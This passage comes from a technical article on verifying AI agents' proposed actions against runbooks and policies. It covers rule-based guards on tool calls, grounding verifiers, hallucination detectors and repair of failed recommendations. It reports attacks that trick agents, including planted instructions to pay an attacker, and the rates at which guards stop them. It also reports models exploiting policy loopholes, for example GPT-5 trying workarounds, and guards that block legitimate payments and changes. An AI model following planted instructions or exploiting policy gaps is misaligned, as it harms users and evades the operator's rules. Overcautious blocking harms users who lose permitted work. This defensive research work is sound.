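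If the assistant is an agent, its actions already have much of this form, because a tool call consists of a tool's name and its settings. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that intercepts these ordinary calls and checks them before they run. Free text must first be translated into this form, usually by a language model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that does this. Its *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of an employee who asks whether they can take parental leave after 18 months of full-time work. Several models translate the question and the assistant's "yes" into variables, such as 18 months of service. A logic program then compares these with the company's rule, which requires full-time work and more than 12 months of service.

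The service's main results closely match the three marks. "Valid" means that the rules prove the claim, "invalid" that they contradict it, and "satisfiable" that it could be true or false depending on unstated conditions. The logic is reliable, but the translation may be wrong or incomplete. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake. Similarly, if the disk form had only a "logs" field, with no way to record which kind, the translation would lose the most important word in the bad advice. Any words the translation leaves out should therefore count as unchecked.

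The form shouldn't rely on the assistant's own statements for facts about the world either. If the assistant writes that the storage team has approved the deletion, the form still needs the approval record. Sankar and colleagues take such facts from the underlying database and a log of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy a rule just by claiming that someone has agreed.

### What silence in the documents means

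The restart is marked "not mentioned", so the operator has to decide whether to disallow anything the documents don't list or allow anything they don't forbid.

Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, makes the first choice. It denies every request unless a rule permits it, and a prohibition overrides any permission. Sankar and colleagues use a similar scheme with two further conditions. For a proposed call in context $c$,

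$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

At least one permit $p$ must hold, every applicable requirement $r$ must hold, no prohibition $f$ may apply, and the program must be able to evaluate all of them. The disk case would have permits for compressing application logs and for calling the storage team. Compressing the logs would require meeting the 7-day limit, and calling the storage team would require that the disk still be above 90% full. The restart fails because no permit covers it. The call to the storage team also fails if the disk reading is missing, because missing data counts as an error.

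A permit list protects against dangers that nobody anticipated, but it also blocks any legitimate work left off the list. Sankar and colleagues tested their software on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, in sessions that let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attempts to trick the agents into harmful actions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, but it stayed at about 75% in telecom, where those tasks rarely required a change. So most of the drop on ordinary tasks came from using a permit list that allowed no changes, and a fuller list should reduce it.

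Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured a milder case in *NOMOS*. Their software turns a written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls. In simulated banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. The rules cut the success rate of planted instructions to pay an attacker from 46.5% to zero, but they also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. The refused payments included one for a genuine bill, which was blocked because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

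Allowing whatever isn't forbidden avoids these refusals, but it relies on the document's writers having foreseen every harm. A runbook that forbids deleting transaction logs might not mention moving them to a temporary folder that the server empties each night. Missing facts are also more dangerous under this choice. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks an action while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until a condition holds. If the backup report hasn't arrived, "don't delete logs that are missing from the backup" allows a deletion that "delete only logs that are in the backup" would stop, even though the two rules sound equivalent.

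Denial is the better default for production databases, payments and drug doses, where a needless refusal usually does less harm than a wrong action. Shopping tips and commands that only display information can be allowed by default. Under either default, the engineer should be told that the runbook doesn't cover a restart, not that it forbids one.

Neither default resolves an ambiguous document. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found 17 places where the text supported more than one reading. Some situations weren't covered, and some rules left out an edge case, conflicted with each other, relied on an undefined concept, or didn't say whether one permitted step could follow another. For example, the airline policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but doesn't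 address cancelling it and booking another. Each of those steps can be permitted on its own, so a closed list won't necessarily prevent the combination.

Models filled these gaps differently. GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, Kimi-K2-Thinking tended to refuse them, and Mistral-Large-3 was the least consistent. The retail policy also had gaps, but they caused no problems because the order system rejected a second change however the agent read the policy. Cao recommends clarifying the policy, since one added sentence settles every later case.

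### Checks that need no language model

Once the proposal is a form, ordinary code can check several of its fields:

- Is this action, on this target, in the approved list?
- Is the setting within the permitted range?
- Is the cited document in force, going by its version number and dates?
- Does the user's login carry the authority to do this?

Both steps of the bad advice fail the first check, so the program can stop there. The age limit matters for a near miss such as "compress application logs older than 5 days", which passes the first check but fails the second.

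Tools often give no warning when an agent makes a mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of the failures it observed on τ²-bench airline tasks were silent. In these cases, the agent left the database in the wrong state, and the tools returned no error because they accepted any correctly formed request.

Rules can catch many actions that break policy. Yu and colleagues tested rules on an agent with 26 billion parameters. The rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the written policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making fewer changes (116 instead of 353), but it still completed more tasks successfully. Each check took microseconds.

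A language model used as the checker can be far too lenient. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 that a rule-based program had found invalid. Current models are much stronger, but a program still has the advantage of applying the same rule the same way every time.

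But if the rule is wrong, the program will enforce the mistake just as consistently. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the code that follows permits only amounts below $500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500.

Larger mistakes are common when a language model drafts the rules. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules drafted from the airline policy and 13% of those drafted from the retail policy. One retail rule was meant to make the agent identify customers first, but it blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two needed to do that. Code that compared each rule with the list of tools could find such defects.

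It couldn't detect a rule that ran but had the wrong meaning. The software turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught this by running the rule against recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. An operator could test the disk rules against past incidents in the same way. A reversed rule about the storage team would refuse a series of calls on the days when the disk was fullest.

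Other requirements can't be checked from a form's settings. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy concern procedure, such as whether the customer explicitly agreed after seeing a summary. They tested checks written as code that had access to a call's settings but not the conversation. These checks lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right in all four attempts from 72% to 58%, largely because the code blocked legitimate changes, while GPT 5.4's share rose from 46% to 52%. Using a second model that read the whole conversation raised the shares to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58% for GPT 5.4. Checking procedural requirements therefore seems to need either a model-based verifier or a reliable record of who agreed to what.

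Some deciding facts appear in neither the conversation nor the policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the identity of a document's recipient as an example. In the disk example, such a fact might be whether a second server is still reading the old logs.

### Matching a proposal to the nearest permitted entry

An approved list is only useful if the program can recognise its entries when they are worded differently. For example, an assistant might write "gzip the old app logs" where the list has "compress application logs".

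*KBQA-R1* (2026) deals with a similar problem in answering questions from Freebase, a large database of facts. The model has to name the relation it wants to follow, such as the one linking a character to stories, and it sometimes invents a name. A program therefore scores the proposed name for similarity against every relation available at that point and takes the best match. The score decides what happens next:

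| Best similarity score | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Accepts, and uses the matching relation |
| From 0.3 up to 0.95 | Accepts tentatively, and shows the model the closest alternatives |
| Below 0.3 | Rejects, and returns the available relations so that the model can choose again |

Removing the matching and the tiers together lowered the system's score on one set of questions from 86.1 to 67.1 out of 100. This result doesn't show how much the tiers contribute by themselves.

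In a sample run, the model specified a relation called "character_appearing", and the program followed one called "appears_in_stories" without reporting the substitution. This led to the right answer, and a bad match would only have led to a wrong one. Substituting actions this way is much riskier. "Delete transaction logs" is worded much like "delete temporary logs", which a company might well permit, and a silent substitution would run a command that nobody had proposed.

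The tiers can still work for actions if they are stricter. The program should check for prohibitions first, so that a forbidden action can't pass by resembling a permitted one. It should automatically accept a recommendation only if the action and target are the same as in the source, even if worded differently, and the settings match exactly. In the middle tier, a person should choose among the alternatives before anything runs. The two cut-off values suit Freebase relations, so an operator would have to set new ones from its own cases.

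A program can also look for a small correction instead of a similar phrase. For calls that a rule had blocked because of the calls' settings, Sankar and colleagues had a program search for a similar call that the rules allowed and that kept the user's purpose. It found one for 88 of 252 calls, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search afterwards, so no agent used the corrections. For the disk, changing a 5-day limit to 7 would be such a correction, but replacing deletion with compression would be a new recommendation and should be presented to the engineer as one.

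### Errors made in splitting

Splitting a recommendation can change its meaning, most easily by dropping a condition. If "call the storage team if the disk stays above 90% full" becomes "call the storage team", the shortened version matches the runbook even when nobody has tried compression. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) scores each piece of evidence again against the full claim to restore context lost in splitting. It gives a separate label to cases this doesn't solve, where evidence supports a claim locally but hidden context defeats it.

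Lost context can also cause needless refusals. Kang and colleagues gave their verifier a checklist drawn from the airline policy, first alone and then with the policy's full text. With the checklist alone, the verifier blocked 60.1% of the calls it checked, compared with 44.1% when it also had the full text, which showed which items didn't apply.

A dropped negation is worse. Suppose the splitter turns "never delete transaction logs" into the statement "delete transaction logs" and stores "never" as a separate note. A program that compares only the statements will find that the runbook's prohibition supports the bad advice. The splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026) guard against this by requiring words such as "not" to stay inside the relation they negate. Hypothetical remarks need similar care. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a splitter that treats everything as checkable will extract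 those too. For example, "On a test server you could just delete them" shouldn't become a proposal to delete the logs.

Such slips seem to be rare in ordinary factual text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split out of 15 answers. They found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense without the surrounding text. Runbooks depend more on conditions and sequence than biographies do, so their error rate could be higher.

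*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that statements with several parts, when checked as one unit, tended to pass even if the evidence supported only some of the parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, and otherwise made no difference or did harm. There seems to be no general test for whether a split preserves the truth of the original, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found none in the work it covered. The safest course is to check the parts and then the original sentence.

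Even when a recommendation is split perfectly, checking each step separately can miss errors in how the steps fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events so that every statement stayed true but the story became misleading. They measured how often a checker scored the accurate version above the misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. A method that checked one fact at a time with GPT-4o mini scored 50.5%. The same model reading the whole text scored 64.2%, which is still poor. GPT-4o mini is an older model, but the fact-by-fact method would have trouble with any model because it discards the order of events before checking begins.

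Without a history of earlier steps, rules that look at one request at a time also can't detect a swap of two steps in a procedure, such as compression and the call to the storage team. Sankar and colleagues log events and let rules refer to the log, for instance to require that a certain step has already happened. Of the 1,702 calls their software stopped on τ²-bench, 411 involved a missing earlier step or a wrong order, though 164 of those broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

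Steps from different documents can also clash. The disk runbook permits compression, and a maintenance guide might permit restarting the server, but a restart halfway through compression could leave a damaged archive. Similarly, the airline policy lets a basic economy passenger upgrade and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, but it doesn't state whether someone may upgrade in order to change. According to Cao, when the benchmark's maintainers revised two tasks that depended on this question, they allowed the workaround in one and refused it in the other. A checker can avoid guessing by treating the sequence as a separate part and marking it "not mentioned" unless some document sets out those steps in that order.

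## Checking the parts against the source documents

In a grounding check, a search program selects passages from the source documents, and a verifier scores each part of the recommendation against each passage. The system keeps the best score for each part, since one passage is enough to support a part, and combines these into a single score for the recommendation. It then uses that score to decide whether to pass, repair or block the recommendation.

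### Choosing passages and scoring each part

The verifier can run its own search instead of relying on the passages that the assistant answered from. Suppose the assistant recommends deleting transaction logs after its search missed the runbook and returned a page on why the logs grow. A verifier that checks only that page would have to mark the deletion "not mentioned". A second search for the proposed action, "delete transaction logs", might find the runbook's instruction never to do so.

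Giving the verifier every document would make the second search unnecessary, but long inputs tend to make verifiers less accurate. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to check claims against evidence placed inside an unrelated article about llamas. They varied the position of the evidence and the total length, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, and it was lower when the evidence was away from the beginning or end. With the evidence in the middle, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on one set of claims fell from 83% at 2,000 tokens to 71% at 8,000. When the evidence came first, length made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied much less, so the effect depends on the model. Runbooks for similar faults would probably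 distract a verifier more than an unrelated article does.

The same models judged up to 83% of the claims correctly with no evidence. A verifier that relies on memory like this could approve a restart because restarts are common advice, even if the runbook doesn't include one.

Very short passages cause a different problem, because each may contain only some of the evidence for a part. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim twice. A language model first compares the claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences and, for each window, labels it as entailed, contradicted or not in the context. The model then checks the claim against the whole text, with a hint about where to look if one of the windows gave a clear result. In the paper's example, a claim about who can extend a free trial depends on three sentences that no single window contains, so only the second check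 can confirm it. The instruction to call the storage team could also need a check against the whole runbook if the 90% limit were in one section and the rest of the evidence in another.

Keeping the best score for each part is risky when passages disagree. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support:

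$$\text{score}(c) = \max_{k} P(\text{entailed} \mid k, c) \;-\; \max_{k} P(\text{contradicted} \mid k, c).$$

Here $c$ is a claim and $k$ ranges over the passages, so the support and the contradiction may come from different passages. Suppose the knowledge base still holds an old runbook that allowed engineers to delete transaction logs. If the old runbook supports the deletion at 0.95 and the current one contradicts it at 0.97, the best supporting score is 0.95, but the difference is −0.02. Without a rule that counts contradictions, a single outdated page can override a current prohibition. RT4CHART is stricter in its first round, where one contradicting window outweighs any number of supporting ones.

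### Combining the scores

The table uses invented numbers to show three ways of combining the parts' scores. The second recommendation follows the runbook, and the third is the same except for the age limit.

| Recommendation | Scores of its parts | Lowest | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete transaction logs older than 3 days, then restart the database | 0.05, 0.04, 0.40, 0.03 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.13 |
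| Compress application logs older than 7 days, then call the storage team if the disk stays above 90% full | 0.97 for each of five parts | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| The same, but with logs older than 5 days | 0.97 for four parts, 0.30 for the age limit | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

All three methods reject the bad advice. But four good scores offset the wrong age limit in the average, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would show that limit to the engineer.

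A recommendation's score can be the lowest score among its parts or the product of their scores. Multiplying treats the scores as independent probabilities, so the result falls as parts are added: five parts at 0.97 give $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$, and twelve give 0.69. If each of five parts really has a 97% chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is between 85%, if no two parts ever fail at once, and 97%, if the parts always fail together, for example because they all rest on one passage that the verifier has misread. The product is therefore close to the lower bound, and the lowest score is the upper bound.

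Multiplying the scores also penalises length. With a threshold of 0.9, it would block any recommendation with four or more parts that each scored 0.97. The product is also only meaningful if the scores are probabilities, which raw verifier scores usually aren't until someone calibrates them. Using the lowest score avoids both problems, though it ignores that a long procedure has more chances for error. It seems the better default for a runbook, provided the order of the steps counts as a part too.

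Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared scoring an answer by its lowest sentence score with scoring it by the average. The two methods were judged by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Using the lowest score instead of the average raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.81 on RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages, and from 0.61 to 0.70 on meeting summaries. Bouke found no clear difference on a third dataset, which consisted of short answers, or on RAGTruth when using smaller models for the scoring.

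Any strict rule also compounds the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly fails 5% of supported parts, and its mistakes are independent, requiring every part to pass will block about 23% of fully supported recommendations with five parts.

### How the main verifiers work

An entailment model is a small network trained on labeled pairs of texts. It takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. This takes little compute because the model doesn't generate text. *Decomposed Entailment* describes a system in which a language model splits the answer into claims once, and an entailment model about a twentieth of its size checks every claim. The main weakness of entailment models is that their training data is mostly general sentence pairs, which may not resemble a technical document.

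MiniCheck and AlignScore are also small, but their developers trained them specifically to decide whether a longer text supports a claim. They can take several passages at once, which helps when the evidence is scattered.

A span detector such as LettuceDetect labels every token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It can therefore underline "3 days" without anyone splitting the recommendation first, but it doesn't return the passage that shows the error. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) introduces newer versions that also cover code and tool output, which matters for assistants that propose commands. On the code tasks, the larger version, with 2 billion parameters, did much better than language models used as judges. But the errors in the training and test data for those tasks were small changes that the researchers had inserted into correct answers, and detectors often do better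 on inserted errors than on natural ones.

A language model can also act as the judge. It receives the passages, the question and the answer, along with instructions about what counts as support, and often reasons step by step before giving a verdict. An operator can add special rules in plain words, for example that a missing precondition counts as a failure. But a language model needs far more computing than a small checker.

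Removing passages requires no verdict about meaning at all. A language model calculates how probable each word of the answer is with the passages present, and then again without them. Bouke averages the difference over the $n$ tokens of a sentence:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ with the passages present, and $b_i$ is its probability without them. If "older than 7 days" becomes much less probable without the runbook, the runbook probably supports it. If a recommended restart is equally probable either way, the system flags it. Removing one passage at a time also suggests which passage a sentence depends on. Three people examined 120 supported sentences and found that the suggested passage gave at least partial support for 82.5% of them.

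Bouke ran most of these verifiers on the same sentences. The table gives the AUC for finding unsupported sentences.

| Verifier | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Removing all passages | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Language model as judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

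The judge was the most accurate throughout, but on RAGTruth it used about 28 times as much computing per sentence as MiniCheck. Removing all the passages used the least computing when Bouke ran it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That version needed about a forty-seventh of the judge's computing and scored 0.717 on RAGTruth. Adding the passage-removal results to the weaker verifiers' scores improved them, but did not improve MiniCheck with the full text or the judge.

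Passage removal works badly when a model can answer from memory, which may explain the low scores on short factual answers. It can also flag a well-supported step as unsupported if the knowledge base holds two copies of the runbook, because removing either copy changes little. A more dangerous mistake is to accept an unsupported step. For example, a runbook passage that forbids deleting transaction logs still makes the words "transaction logs" more probable, so advice to delete them might appear to be supported by that passage.

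### Errors that models make by themselves

Researchers often build tests by asking a model for a wrong answer or by changing words in a right one. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show that such tests can make detectors look better than they are. They built a test called TRIVIA+ from 3,224 answers that three language models wrote in the ordinary way. Each answer came with its reference text, which was up to 94,000 characters long. Several people labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark unrelated to the question), and each answer took the strictest label given. By that standard, 35% of the answers were unfaithful to the text.

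Chen and colleagues scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of errors flagged). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Detector | HaluEval (deliberate errors) | RAGTruth (natural errors) | TRIVIA+ (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after training on labelled answers | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
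| Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing repeated answers | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The trained detector was almost perfect on deliberate errors, but no detector reached 0.7 on either set of naturally occurring errors. An operator who tested a verifier only by inserting mistakes into good advice would therefore probably overrate it.

The judge did best on TRIVIA+ with only a carefully written prompt. Its lead is probably larger than the table shows, because Chen and colleagues used the test answers to choose the other two detectors' thresholds. Showing the judge a few difficult examples or rewriting its prompt with an automatic tool did not improve its results.

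Still, an F1 of 0.694 is modest. The judge caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of its flags were right. Its F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest reference texts to 0.62 on those longer than 5,000 characters, while the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Even after training, individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each sentence needed several labels.

The choice of labels can change how good a verifier seems. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels with ones from a language model, the F1 of a judge given a few examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929. The score rose because the judge often agreed with the model that supplied the labels, even though it was no better at finding errors.

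Missing labels have the opposite effect, because when a verifier finds a real but unmarked error, it is counted as a false alarm. RAGTruth had many missing labels. In one subset of 408 answers, a later review raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then reviewed the whole test set and found errors in 676 answers that previously had no marks. About a quarter of the newly marked passages contained faulty numbers or logic. For example, a source reported 100 sick people, 5 of them crew, but the model wrote 100 passengers and 5 crew.

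On the corrected test set, RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.845, compared with 0.724 for Vectara's commercial detector and 0.681 for LettuceDetect. On the 408-answer subset, their scores were 0.776, 0.424 and 0.371. LettuceDetect's flags on that subset were right 92% of the time, but it caught only 23% of the bad answers. RT4CHART's check cost about one US cent per answer with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model.

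Most of this advantage seems to come from using a language model as the judge. GPT-4o mini reached 0.727 on the subset with a single prompt and no splitting into claims. Splitting helped much more with finding the faulty words, raising the F1 from 0.081 to 0.404. That makes it useful for repair and for showing an engineer which step is doubtful. The comparison may favour language models, because the researchers used one to select which of RAGTruth's old labels to review.

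RT4CHART identified only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source as contradictions, though it may have flagged others as merely unsupported. Confusing the two labels does little harm if the operator blocks everything the documents don't mention, but it could let through the deletion of transaction logs if the operator allows unmentioned actions.

Changing the judge can change the balance between missed errors and false alarms. With GLM-4.7 as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART caught 98% of the bad answers in the subset and 99% in the full set, but its precision in the full set fell from 78% to 66%. Anyone who switches to a newer judge should therefore expect to set the threshold again.

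### Amazon Bedrock's grounding check

Companies can also buy a grounding check. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes the one in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications with language models. The check accepts up to 100,000 characters of grounding source, 1,000 of the user's query, and 5,000 of the model's response. If the application supplies several sources, Bedrock evaluates them together.

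The check returns a grounding score, which measures whether the source supports the response, and a relevance score, which measures whether the response addresses the query. Suppose the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks about Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant, but the source doesn't support it. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but doesn't answer the question. An assistant that answered the disk question with correct steps from a runbook about network faults would also give a grounded but irrelevant response.

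The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. A threshold of 1 isn't allowed because it would block everything. If either score is below its threshold, Bedrock replaces the response with a fixed message or, if the operator prefers, only reports the result.

AWS supports the check for summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions. The default version, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard version can also handle reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7 for those uses. The two versions can score the same response differently, so AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds before switching. An update that leaves out the version setting returns the check to Classic, which could unintentionally change what gets blocked.

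Advice in reply to a question may count as question answering, but AWS doesn't list tool calls or multi-step procedures among the supported uses. The relevance score could also miss an unnecessary step, such as the restart, because Bedrock processes a response in pieces and treats all of it as relevant if any piece is. The grounding score covers the whole response, so it doesn't show which part is wrong. A company could avoid both problems by sending each part of the recommendation as a separate response. For an agent, the check has to finish before any command runs. When a response appears word by word, Bedrock may mark it irrelevant only after the user has seen it all.

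### Advice that comes from memory

A model can write a sentence from memory and then attach a citation to a suitable passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens with a substitution test:

1. They asked a model a question and gave it five passages.
2. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages.
3. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again.
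4. If the model gave the false number, they concluded that it had used the passages. If it repeated the original number, it had relied on memory.

The researchers left out answers that contained neither the original number nor the altered one, and questions that contained the original. In one case, they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of the passages. In another, the same model followed an altered passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

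The main test used 800 questions for each of six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, drew 1.2% of its claims from memory, and Qwen2.5-14B drew 13.3%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell where a claim had come from.

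These rates depend on how implausible the false number is. The main test usually shifted dates by 18 to 40 years. When Abbas and colleagues shifted them by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. The lower figures are probably better estimates of ordinary reliance on memory, since rejecting an absurd date is good judgment. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but also mentioned the true one and added that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as claims from the passages. An early version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates because it left the passages' titles unchanged, so models could still find the true year there.

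Abbas and colleagues then ran entailment models on the answers and the altered passages to see whether claims from memory would get less support. The average AUC across four entailment models and all six language models was 0.53, and no result was reliably better than guessing. Checking only the cited passage made no difference.

The researchers call this blindness structural because, in their view, a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a test of support is bound to pass. This explanation fits unaltered documents well. If a passage gives 1977 and the answer is 1977, the passage supports the answer wherever the model got it. That is acceptable to an operator who only wants supported actions. Advice to compress application logs older than 7 days is just as safe if it came from the model's memory.

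But the structural explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because the substitution had removed the true number from every passage. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and the cited passage contradicted the claim and never contained its number. For cited claims based on the passages, the passage contained the number in 96.5% of cases. An entailment model should be able to detect that difference, but the one the researchers examined gave the claims from memory a higher average support score, 0.329 compared with 0.214.

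That suggests the entailment models are weak on dates and numbers, perhaps because a claim and a passage that differ only in the year are otherwise alike. But the claims from memory were often true and the altered ones often absurd, so the verifier may have scored claims higher when they agreed with its training data. It may also have performed poorly on this material in general, since both averages are low even though the right number was available for nearly all the passage-based claims. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that MiniCheck or a strong language model would fail in the same way, because the support checks used only entailment models.

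For the disk runbook, an operator can test whether the verifier's score reflects a changed age limit by scoring "compress application logs older than 7 days" and the same sentence with 3 days. If the scores are close, the verifier can't be trusted with age limits, and an ordinary program should compare the numbers. The operator can also reuse the substitution test by changing the 7 to a 9 in a test copy of the runbook and seeing whether the assistant's advice changes too.

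Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods for detecting claims from memory without asking the question twice. The best ones measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number, and reached an average AUC of 0.79. Removing one passage at a time reached 0.61. Even the best methods mainly measured what the model already knew, and a model that knows a number doesn't always answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. If a false flag does as much harm as a missed claim, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half the flags are right, and at best 45% were.

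### Repairing a failed recommendation

When one part of a recommendation fails, the system can block the whole thing or try to fix that part. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deleting a failed claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a language model rewrite it. The comparison used 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A verifier based on Qwen2.5-32B scored each claim, and claims below 0.5 went to repair. Before accepting new text, the paper's system checked it for numbers, dates or names that weren't in the source, then ran the verifier again. If a rewrite failed, the system tried source text, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

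Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained unsupported content. The last three columns show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers with unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
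| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, which makes the trade-off fairly credible, but their estimates of its size varied widely. The judge from the same model family as the verifier measured the largest improvement. Some of that improvement may reflect the similarity between the two models, since the verifier had already removed what a similar model would flag.

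The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. According to their labels, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims it was tested on, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. It wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported claims, and because the answers averaged almost nine claims each, few went unedited. The annotators missed many errors, so some of these edits were probably justified, but nobody has established how many.

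The amount of text kept is a poor measure of usefulness. One answer told the reader to scroll to the "Default browser" section of a settings page, but the source called that section "Web browser". Rewriting corrected the name, while deletion removed the whole instruction. In a restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a source sentence about a confusing menu. This counted as keeping the claim, even though the new sentence didn't preserve its meaning.

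Deleting the parts that fail verification can do more harm in a procedure than in a summary. If the verifier rejects only the first step of the bad disk advice, deletion leaves the engineer with "Restart the database." If it wrongly rejects the condition about the disk staying above 90% full, deletion leaves an unconditional instruction to call the storage team. So the system has to check the whole repaired recommendation again, including the order of its steps and anything now missing, preferably with a different verifier from the one that guided the repair.

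A wrong setting is the easiest error to fix, because the runbook gives the exact value and the rest of the step can stay. If the runbook doesn't support the action or its target, little of the advice is worth keeping, so it is safer to block the recommendation and show the engineer the runbook's instructions.

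## Measuring confidence in a proposed action

A grounding score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a recommendation has a 90% chance of being supported, let alone correct. The share of high-scoring recommendations that are supported depends partly on how often the assistant makes unsupported ones. Suppose a verifier gives at least 0.9 to 90% of supported recommendations and to 10% of unsupported ones. If half of the assistant's recommendations are supported, 90% of the high-scoring ones will be. If only a fifth are supported, perhaps because a batch of new servers has no runbooks yet, the figure drops to 69% with the same verifier.

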